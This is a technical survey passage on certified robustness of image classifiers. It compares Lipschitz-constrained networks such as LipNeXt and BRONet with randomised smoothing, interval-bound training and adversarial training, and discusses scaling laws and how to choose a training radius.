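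Extra training data can raise certified accuracy more than a better network design. Many teams now add images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, adding 4 million generated images raises BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. This 7.7-point gain is larger than BRONet's 5.8-point lead over SLL, an older design, when neither uses generated data.

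Comparisons also depend on who trained the networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, Hu and colleagues list LiResNet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 as 26.2%, a figure they took from BRONet's developers. LiResNet's developers had reported about 30% with their EMMA loss. The two versions may have differed in architecture or settings, but the choice of figure changes the ranking. BRONet scored 29.0%, which is almost three points above the first figure and about one point below the second.

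Small differences in certified accuracy may be noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a certified accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Results also vary between training runs. *LiST* trained each of its networks three times, and for those with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.3 points. The tables for BRONet and LipNeXt don't include standard deviations.

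The test set may be reduced. Hu and colleagues ran some experiments on only 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where a LipNeXt with a billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 30.0% at radius 1. On all 1,000 classes, a network of the same size reached 21.1%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table below gives the published figures for four designs. All the networks with generated data also had the real training images.

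| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
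| SLL layers in LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Hu and colleagues give no figure for AOL with generated data, and neither do BRONet's creators.

Without generated data, the best network depends on the radius. The larger LipNeXt leads at 36/255, the smaller one at 72/255, and AOL at 108/255. SLL also beats both versions of LipNeXt at 108/255, although Hu and colleagues name AOL's result as the only exception to their lead. A user who needs that radius and has no generated images would therefore do better with the older AOL or SLL, but would lose at least eight points of clean accuracy.

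The two rows for SLL do not isolate the effect of generated data, because BRONet's creators obtained the second by putting SLL layers into the LiResNet architecture and training them with their own loss. They did the same with six other types of layer, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. This 1.9-point spread is much smaller than the 12-point gap between the two SLL rows, so the choice of layer seems to matter less than the architecture, loss and data together. However, memory limits put some layers at a disadvantage, since the network could have only two LOT layers or six Cayley layers, while it had twelve with BRO, SLL or SOC. Prach and colleagues also compared layers under a single protocol, although Prach helped to create AOL.

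With generated data, LipNeXt leads at every radius. Its 256-million-parameter version has almost four times as many parameters as BRONet but beats it by less than one point at each radius. Doubling LipNeXt's size again raises clean accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 0.9 points. This brings clean accuracy to 92.7%, close to the 93.0% that *LiST* reports for an ordinary 18-layer residual network trained without generated data.

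The largest LipNeXt has an unusual result on CIFAR-100 with generated data. Its clean accuracy is 63.6% and its certified accuracies are 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3%. It classifies 8.4% of the images correctly with a certified radius below 36/255, and 16.0% with a radius between 36/255 and 72/255. For the other seven layer types in the same table, the first group is slightly larger than the second, at about 12% against 11%. This difference does not prove an error, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

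### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii on ImageNet, so the table has two clean accuracies for each model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
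| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks, so a summary that combines the best number from each column would be misleading.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt gains 3 points over earlier work at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. The 3-point gain is over BRONet trained without generated images. Against BRONet trained with 2 million generated images, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points, and the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt falls 0.4 points behind. LipNeXt used no generated images here, so it might improve with them. At radius 1, the only competitor is a LiResNet with about a fortieth of the parameters.

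These numbers come from Hu and colleagues, who released LipNeXt in January 2026 and presented it later that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers there do not normally retrain a network with two billion parameters. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction, and no later paper seems to report higher certified accuracy on these benchmarks. Brau and colleagues add that, because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the whole computation, so a reproduction should check the certificates as well as the accuracy.

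### Randomised smoothing

Other methods offer different combinations of guarantee and cost.

| Method | Guarantee | Network runs per image | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | certain, if the bound is correct | 1 | Euclidean |
| Randomised smoothing | small stated chance of error | thousands to tens of thousands | Euclidean |
| Interval-bound training | certain, if the bounds are correct | about 2 for each radius tested | max norm |
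| Adversarial training | none | 1 | either |

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, works with any base classifier. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every input value. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier outputs the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

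where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Ψ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Suppose the base classifier outputs class A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and the input lies a distance z inside that region. A noisy copy leaves the region only if the noise pushes it more than z towards the boundary, so p_A = Ψ(z/σ) and Ψ⁻¹(p_A) = z/σ. Moving the input by a distance e then changes Ψ⁻¹(p_A) by at most e/σ. A flat boundary is the worst case, so Ψ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every base classifier. The same holds for Ψ⁻¹(p_B). When two scores have separate Lipschitz constants, the radius is the margin divided by the sum of the constants. Here the sum is 2/σ, which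 gives the formula above.

The noise therefore limits the Lipschitz constant, as constrained layers do. More noise makes the constant smaller, but it also obscures the image and brings the two probabilities closer together.

A program cannot compute p_A exactly, so it uses a sample to estimate a lower limit for p_A that keeps the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, that limit is 0.9931 and the radius is at most 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius is 3.81σ. Even an image that is easy to classify therefore needs many noisy copies to get a large radius.

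Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses. They also object that lowering it takes many more noisy copies, but the number of copies grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the permitted error, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. The baseline amount of computation is a bigger problem. Hu and colleagues put it at thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports tests with large samples even on small devices, using 100,000 on a Jetson Orin Nano and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi 4.

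LipNeXt's size offsets only a little of this difference. If the compute needed for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, one run with two billion parameters takes as much compute as 40 runs with 50 million.

Randomised methods seem to certify more ImageNet images at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at radius 1.5 for its method, HyCAS. This is 2.1 points above the closest competitor, so the competitor had 30.6%. Certified accuracy cannot increase with the radius, so both methods would have at least these accuracies at radius 1, where LipNeXt has 22.4%.

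On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the HyCAS paper reports a certified accuracy of 8.5% at radius 2. With 100,000 samples, the standard formula limits the radius to 0.95, and reaching 2 would take about 10¹⁶ samples. HyCAS must therefore use a different certificate, and a user would have to check its proof separately. The competitor's 30.6% at radius 1.5 is within the standard limit, which is 1.91 for the σ of 0.5 used in that test.

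### Training with interval bounds

Interval-bound training is designed for perturbations measured in the max norm. Like Fast-Lip, it computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, but it continues to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction cannot change.

The ranges can be much too wide because the method treats neurons as independent. The earlier example f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 when x does. Interval arithmetic gives the first neuron a range from 1.5 to 4.5 and the second a range from 1 to 3. It therefore gives their difference a range from −1.5 to 3.5, five times as wide as the true range. Training on these worst-case scores leads to weights that keep the ranges narrow.

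The guarantee is deterministic, and computing both ends of each range takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network. But each computation tests only one radius, whereas a Lipschitz network's margin gives the certified radius directly.

Some research also uses smaller networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a seven-layer convolutional network, which it describes as widely adopted in the field, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For Tiny-ImageNet, it uses a coarser last convolution to save computation.

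The tables for LipNeXt and BRONet don't report max-norm results, but converting the radius allows a partial comparison with interval-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers every max-norm perturbation up to 1.95/255, slightly below 2/255, a common test radius for these networks. LipNeXt's best result at 108/255 therefore implies a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at 1.95/255. An interval-trained network would have to exceed 55.8% to be the better choice at that max-norm radius.

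For a max-norm guarantee at 8/255, the other common radius, a Euclidean certificate would need a radius about four times the largest in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 table. A method designed for the max norm is a better starting point at that radius. A max-norm certificate at 2/255 implies a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, because a Euclidean attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single input value.

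### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attacks only approximate the worst perturbation within the allowed radius, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can be small even when the worst-case loss is large, so adversarial training does not prove that the network is robust on any image.

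In practice, it often gives better accuracy under the attacks that researchers have tried. *LiST* includes an adversarially trained network in its CIFAR-10 comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The adversarially trained network is about 10 points more accurate than the LiST network on clean inputs and 9 points more accurate under attack. But no proof limits how far a stronger attack could reduce its accuracy, whereas the LiST network's accuracy is proven to be at least 63.1% under any attack at 36/255.

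The certified accuracy of larger Lipschitz networks is now not far below these empirical results. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the images at radius 0.42, while the adversarially trained network still classified 61.9% correctly under attack at radius 0.5. However, this LipNeXt model has 512 million parameters and used generated data in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training method is more efficient.

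Generated data helps adversarial training too. Brau and colleagues report that the record empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved with 300 million generated images. They state no norm or radius for this figure, so it does not belong in a table beside Euclidean results at a radius of 36/255.

### Segmentation and text

Most published results concern image classification, but the certificate also works for other outputs. *LipSSD* applied Lipschitz constraints to object detection in July 2026. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel.

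Certified accuracy for segmentation depends on how many pixels an attacker could misclassify with a perturbation of a given size. Each pixel has its own margin and hence its own certified radius. Treating the pixels separately would assume that one perturbation can change the prediction at every pixel whose radius is smaller than the perturbation. A Lipschitz bound on the complete output gives a tighter limit, because changing one pixel's scores uses up part of the total change that the bound allows. In Euclidean distance, the squared radii of the misclassified pixels can add up to at most the square of the perturbation's length.

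If four correctly classified pixels have radii 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.2 can change at most two of them, so the certified pixel accuracy is 50%. This is because the squared radii of the changed pixels can sum to at most 0.04. The first two contribute 0.01 each, and the third would add another 0.04. Separate certificates would protect only the fourth pixel and give 25%. The benefit can be much larger in a large image. If a million pixels each have a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of length 1 can change at most 10,000 of them, or 1%, although none of the separate certificates would hold.

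The program only has to sort the pixels by radius and add up the squared radii until the sum reaches the limit. The same list shows how large a perturbation must be to misclassify a given number of pixels. In the example, misclassifying three pixels takes a perturbation of length at least √0.06, or about 0.245. The result is still pessimistic, because the calculation allows any change in the scores up to the Lipschitz limit, including changes that no input can produce.

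Massena and colleagues computed such certificates in less than 0.1 seconds for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They report that their method was about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates. Smoothing is especially slow for segmentation because it needs many runs of a large network and a statistical test for every pixel. One published smoothing method, which they left out of their speed comparison, used 153,600 noisy copies of each image and took 1,204 seconds per image with a similar architecture. That is too slow for a camera in a vehicle, so speed matters more here than in offline classification.

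Text requires a different distance because you can't change a letter by 0.01. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. According to Brau and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended this distance in 2025 to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to it. A single run then certifies robustness to a number of edits.

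If one edit can reduce the gap between two classes by at most 0.8, a margin of 2.0 gives a radius of 2.5, so one or two edits cannot change the prediction. A margin of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.75, which certifies nothing because the smallest change is one edit. The certificate saves more work as the number of edits grows. For a message of 100 characters from an alphabet of 27, there are about 5,400 ways to make one edit and roughly 15 million ways to make two. A program could test every single edit in reasonable time, but not every pair of edits.

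### Do small norm balls describe real threats?

Critics can object that attackers of deployed systems don't limit themselves to tiny Euclidean perturbations, and may put stickers on road signs, rotate images or reword messages. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range moves the image a Euclidean distance of 17.3, far beyond any radius in the tables above. Even brightening every value of an ImageNet image by 1/255 moves it 1.52, which a certificate at radius 1 does not cover.

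Brau and colleagues argue that small perturbations are worth studying because they are the worst case of ordinary noise and can occur without an attacker. A certificate is most useful when engineers can bound the disturbance in advance. For example, storing a camera's signal as whole numbers from 0 to 255 changes each value by at most 0.5/255. For an ImageNet image, the L2 norm of these rounding errors is at most 0.76, so a certificate at radius 1 proves that rounding cannot change the prediction.

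They also point out that the proof does not depend on pixels or a particular norm, as the work on edit distance illustrates. In principle, researchers could choose a distance under which a rotation or a sticker counts as a small change, but they would then have to bound every layer's constant for that distance. The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not measure protection against such changes. Researchers can use them to compare certification methods, but they apply to a deployed system only if someone has shown that the expected disturbances fit within the certified radius.

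## Explaining the loss of accuracy and choosing an operating point

Networks trained for certificates usually misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do, as in the *LiST* experiments. The remedy for this loss of accuracy depends on its cause, which might be the limit on the Lipschitz constant, the images, the layers, the size of the network or a shortage of training data.

### Accuracy with a small constant

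Rescaling the scores changes no prediction, so a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues prove that for any decision boundary, some 1-Lipschitz score has exactly that boundary. One such score is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The constraint therefore limits how fast the score can rise with distance from the boundary, but the boundary can be as intricate as needed.

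Their experiments agree with the theorem. One 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to a nearly fractal, snowflake-shaped curve. Another memorised random labels for the CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy. Random labels often put a boundary between similar images, so many of that network's certified radii were presumably small.

Large radii require classes that lie far apart. Suppose that every image of a cat is at least 2r away from every image of a dog, and define the score

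s(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat).

Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so s is 1-Lipschitz. For a cat, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so s is at least r. For a dog, s is at most −r. This classifier therefore classifies every image correctly and certifies a radius of r for each.

Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that robustness and accuracy are not inherently in conflict, and Béthune and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable. If the classes are separable, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but training may not be able to find it from 50,000 images. Computing s requires the distance to every possible cat image, and a training set contains only a sample of those images.

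### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues used specially constructed data to argue that robustness may be at odds with accuracy. The two can conflict when the most reliable clue is also the easiest to alter.

For example, suppose each input is two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but has the wrong sign in 5% of cases. The second always has the right sign, but is only 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A classifier that uses the sign of the second number is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can change that number by 0.1 can make it always wrong. A classifier that uses the sign of the first number is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

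No classifier can do better on both measures. After the attack, a cat whose first number is right looks exactly like an unaltered dog whose first number is wrong, and the first case is 19 times as common as the second. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points.

The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness depends on the radius. At radii below 0.05, a classifier can protect every input and make no mistakes. Between 0.05 and 0.1, it can classify every unaltered input correctly but protect at most 95% of them. It has to give up clean accuracy to protect more inputs only when the radius is 0.1 or more. The existence of such data therefore does not show whether CIFAR-10 has this conflict at a radius of 36/255.

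Béthune and colleagues describe the two ends of the trade-off for binary classification. One end is the signed distance to the boundary of the most accurate classifier possible, and no classifier with the same accuracy has better certificates. The other end is the classifier with the largest average certified radius, where the radii of misclassified inputs count as negative. This classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing, even if the classes do not overlap.

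They also trained small networks with 0.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and varied the settings of three loss functions. The results formed a curve along which robustness rose as clean accuracy fell. This establishes a trade-off for that architecture and training set, but a larger network or more training images could shift the whole curve.

### What constrained layers can represent

A network's layers may be unable to produce the best 1-Lipschitz score. Zhang and colleagues credit Huster and colleagues with the finding that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent even the absolute value. The usual construction is

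|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The weights into the two neurons are (1, −1) and the weights out of them are (1, 1). Both have Euclidean length √2, so making the layers 1-Lipschitz requires dividing each by √2. The network then computes |x|/2.

Other arrangements of such layers cannot represent |x| either. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no layer can shorten a change in the input. A ReLU layer shortens the change whenever a neuron that carries part of it is off. If all these neurons stay on for every input, the network is linear and has the same slope on both sides of zero.

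This limit mainly affects the certified radii. A classifier that compares |x|/2 with ½ makes the same predictions as one that compares |x| with 1, but its certified radii are half as large. Training it to certify a fixed radius can then reduce its accuracy.

Sorting solves the problem by letting the network compute |x| without any layer having a Lipschitz constant above 1. If a layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 turn these into |x|.

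Brau and colleagues outline a theorem by Anil and colleagues that generalises this example. It applies to any family of L-Lipschitz functions that contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and can take any two values at any two points, if the Lipschitz constraint allows them. On a closed and bounded region, such a family can approximate every L-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Networks with GroupSort, the sorting activation, meet these conditions. But the proof applies to the max norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance.

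According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether this holds for functions with several outputs remains an open question.

A two-class classifier needs only one output. For ten classes, a designer could build ten separate networks with one score each and use the radius m/(2L) instead of m/(√2 · L). Even if the open case of networks with several outputs fails, this alternative reduces the radius by at most a factor of √2, though it may require a much larger model. None of these theorems limits the size of the network or guarantees that training finds the right weights.

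### A stricter limit for the max norm

In the max norm, a layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most 1. This constraint makes some simple tasks hard. Suppose a classifier receives d numbers, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether any of them is 1. Any two different inputs are at distance 1, so a robustness radius of ½ is possible.

A single neuron has to divide its total weight of 1 among d inputs, so at least one input gets at most 1/d. Switching that input from 0 to 1 changes the score by at most 1/d, which limits the radius to 1/(2d). Zhang and colleagues prove that adding layers does not raise this limit as long as each activation acts on one number at a time. Their theorem covers every non-constant task whose answer depends only on how many inputs are 1. With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, the limit is 0.0006, or about 0.16/255.

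The same networks also cannot closely approximate the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. On some input their error is at least ½ − 1/(2d), so for large d they can do little better than a network that always outputs ½, whose error is at most ½.

A neuron that computes the max-norm distance between its input and a learned vector avoids this limit. If the vector is all zeros and each input is 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 0 when every input is 0 and 1 otherwise, so a single neuron solves the task with a radius of ½. Zhang and colleagues show that two layers of such neurons can represent every Boolean function. Networks with MaxMin, the version of GroupSort that sorts pairs, need a depth proportional to d for some of these functions.

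SortNet includes both GroupSort and the distance neuron as special cases. A full sort is slow, so the practical version uses weights that shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next, so that the output can be estimated during training without sorting. In the reported experiments, SortNet had better certified accuracy in the max norm than earlier Lipschitz networks. On a variant of ImageNet, it beat the best earlier result with 22 times less training time.

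### The law of robustness

A network can also have suitable layers but too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small networks can fit noisy data only by having a large Lipschitz constant. For n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters, they show that

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, the part of the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs. The network's mean squared error on the training data is at least ε below σ², so it has fitted some of the noise.

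The theorem relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions that makes a function with a small Lipschitz constant almost constant on most inputs. The proof has three main steps:

1. Take one function with constant L, and labels that are randomly 1 or −1. Because the function hardly varies, the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions.
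3. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which means that L is at least √(nd/p).

The law is close to the best possible. A model with n(d + 1) parameters can store every training input with its label and place a smooth bump at each one, which keeps L near 1 if the inputs are far enough apart.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with 64 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 1.5. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images with 150,528 values each, so √(nd/p) is about 10 for a network with two billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke count 14 million images with about 200,000 values each, which would raise it to 37.

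A network that is 1-Lipschitz on pixel values is consistent with these numbers, because the theorem assumes inputs scaled to a diameter of about 1. The cube of all possible CIFAR images has a diameter of 55.4 in pixel units, so a minimum of 1.5 in the theorem's units is only 0.028 in pixel units. The corresponding figure for ImageNet is about 0.025. A constant of 1 is nearly 40 times larger than either minimum.

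The omitted factors weaken the bound further. Since ε cannot exceed σ², the factor ε/σ is at most σ. If 1% of the labels are wrong, σ is about 0.2, so the bound falls at least fivefold. The formal theorem also requires nε² to be at least 10,000 · ln(8/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and δ = 5%, ε would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for labels between −1 and 1.

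Photographs also don't fit the isoperimetry assumption well when the dimension is taken to be their full pixel count. The sum of all pixel values in a CIFAR image, divided by 55.4, is a 1-Lipschitz score. If the pixel values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the score's standard deviation would be 0.29. If the average brightness of real photographs has a standard deviation of just 0.1, the score's standard deviation is 5.5.

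Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and they cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. For ImageNet they assume a dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and predict that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call this part of their paper highly speculative. The largest LipNeXt has 5 to 50 times fewer parameters than they predict, but with a dimension of 40, nd would be 560 million, which LipNeXt exceeds. So we cannot tell from the law whether today's networks are too small.

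The original law also concerns regression, where the output has to match a number. In classification, L alone means little because rescaling the scores changes L without changing the predicted class. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore study the average of the score's absolute value divided by L, which is the average certified radius of a two-class network. They prove that it is at most of order √(p/(nd)) for networks that fit noisy labels.

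The experiments testing the trend used fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer, all with at least 99% accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius and the average distance to a successful attack both rose with width and then levelled off. This supports the predicted direction, but the networks' test accuracy was only about 50%.

The law applies only to networks that fit noise, so one way to avoid it is to stop training earlier, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. Correcting wrong labels should help for the same reason. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law, because the small network's own parameter count still limits it.

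### Larger networks

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size directly by training LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table gives some of their results, where "width" is the number of channels.

| Blocks | Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
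| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% or 50.1% | 26.8% or 28.9% |

Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters. The first doubling added 3.3 points of certified accuracy and the second added 3.8, so the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Network size therefore limits performance on this task.

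The effect of depth is less clear. Two tables in the paper give different results for a 128-block network of the same width. Certified accuracy stops rising after 64 blocks if the lower figure is used, but continues to rise if the higher one is. In either case, the billion-parameter network with 32 blocks did better than the deeper and shallower networks of the same size.

Larger networks helped mainly by classifying more images correctly, and they did not close the gap between clean and certified accuracy. The narrowest network with 32 blocks could certify 57% of the images it classified correctly, and the widest could certify 58%.

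### More training data

On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network helps much less without more data. When Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, but certified accuracy fell by 0.4 points at 72/255 and 2.6 points at 108/255. They attribute the decline to robust overfitting, in which a network learns margins on its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

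Adding generated images to the training set reversed the decline. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, for the 256-million-parameter network.

| Data set | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +4.7 | +7.1 | +6.6 | +5.3 |

Both runs use the same architecture at the same size, so these gains are better evidence for the value of extra data than comparisons between different designs. On CIFAR-10, the extra data helped most at the largest radius, where the bigger network had lost the most accuracy, which fits the overfitting explanation.

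Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with the logarithm of the number of training images, by about 5% per doubling. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 is about 6.3 doublings, which would add about 32 points if generated images followed this rule. BRONet gained only 7.7 points from that many generated images. Either the gain per doubling falls for larger sets or a generated image helps much less than a real one.

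Adversarial training seems to face a similar slowdown. Brau and colleagues report that the network with the record 74% empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Under their scaling law, accuracy plateaus near 90%, and reaching that plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations.

How much data a network needs also depends on the loss. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. With loss settings that favoured wide margins, accuracy was similar on training and validation images even with few examples, but it soon stopped improving. Settings that favoured a close fit needed more examples to narrow the gap between training and validation accuracy.

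They also suggest that a 1-Lipschitz network of any size can avoid the risk of overfitting if it abstains whenever its score is below a suitable threshold. Their proof gives a bound, independent of network size, on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible way. But for CIFAR images and a threshold of 36/255, their formula gives a VC dimension above 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, and the number of examples needed for the guarantee grows with it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the overfitting in LipNeXt.

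The signs of underfitting and overfitting apply to certified accuracy too. If certified accuracy is low even on the training images and changing the loss settings does not help, the network may be too small or its layers may lose too much of the margin.

### Choosing the training radius

Even with the best available network and data, a developer has to choose a point on the trade-off. Certified accuracy alone does not determine the choice, because a wrong prediction and a correct but unproven one lower it equally.

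Let e be the cost of a wrong prediction, and u the cost of a correct prediction that the network cannot certify at the required radius. If the system acts on every prediction, the average cost per image is

e · (1 − clean accuracy) + u · (clean accuracy − certified accuracy).

One way to set u is to estimate q, the share of inputs that an attacker will perturb. In the worst case, the attacker turns every correct but unproven prediction on these inputs into an error, so u = q · e.

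The *LiST* networks illustrate the calculation. They have different Lipschitz constants, and changing the constant involves the same kind of trade-off as changing the training radius. Their certified accuracies are all for a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Wrong | Correct but unproven | Cheapest of the four if u/e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4 | 21.8% | 16.1% | above 0.33 |
| L = 16 | 14.5% | 38.3% | 0.07 to 0.33 |
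| L = 32 | 13.3% | 55.9% | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L = 128 | 11.4% | 87.8% | below 0.06 |

If an attacker perturbs one input in ten, L = 16 is the best choice, although L = 4 has a much higher certified accuracy. L = 1 would be better than L = 4 only if a correct but uncertified prediction were 1.7 times as bad as an error, which is hard to imagine.

When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255, it made 16 more errors per 100 ImageNet images. It left 18.6 images per 100 correct but unproven at radius 1. The version trained for 36/255 classified 57.0 images per 100 correctly, so even if it could certify none of them at radius 1, it would leave only 38.4 more images per 100 correct but unproven. Training for radius 1 is therefore worthwhile only if u is more than 16/38.4, or 42%, of e.

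This calculation can overstate the harm from unproven predictions, since many of them may be stable, as they probably were for L = 128. A developer can replace certified accuracy with accuracy under attack in the formula, but the result is then an estimate that a stronger attack could prove wrong.

If the system sends every uncertified prediction to a person, the calculation must include the share of images that the network certifies but gets wrong, which benchmark tables usually omit. Suppose a review costs 1 and always finds the right answer, while a certified error costs 50. Network A certifies correct predictions for 62% of the images and wrong ones for 4%, so 34% need review and the average cost per image is 0.34 + 2.00 = 2.34. Network B certifies correct predictions for 50% and wrong ones for 1%, so its average cost is 0.49 + 0.50 = 0.99, less than half of A's despite its lower certified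 accuracy.

A developer could choose the training radius as follows:

1. Set the required radius from the disturbances expected in use.
2. Decide whether the system will act on unproven predictions or refer them to a person, and estimate the costs.
3. Train several networks with training radii from half to twice the required radius.
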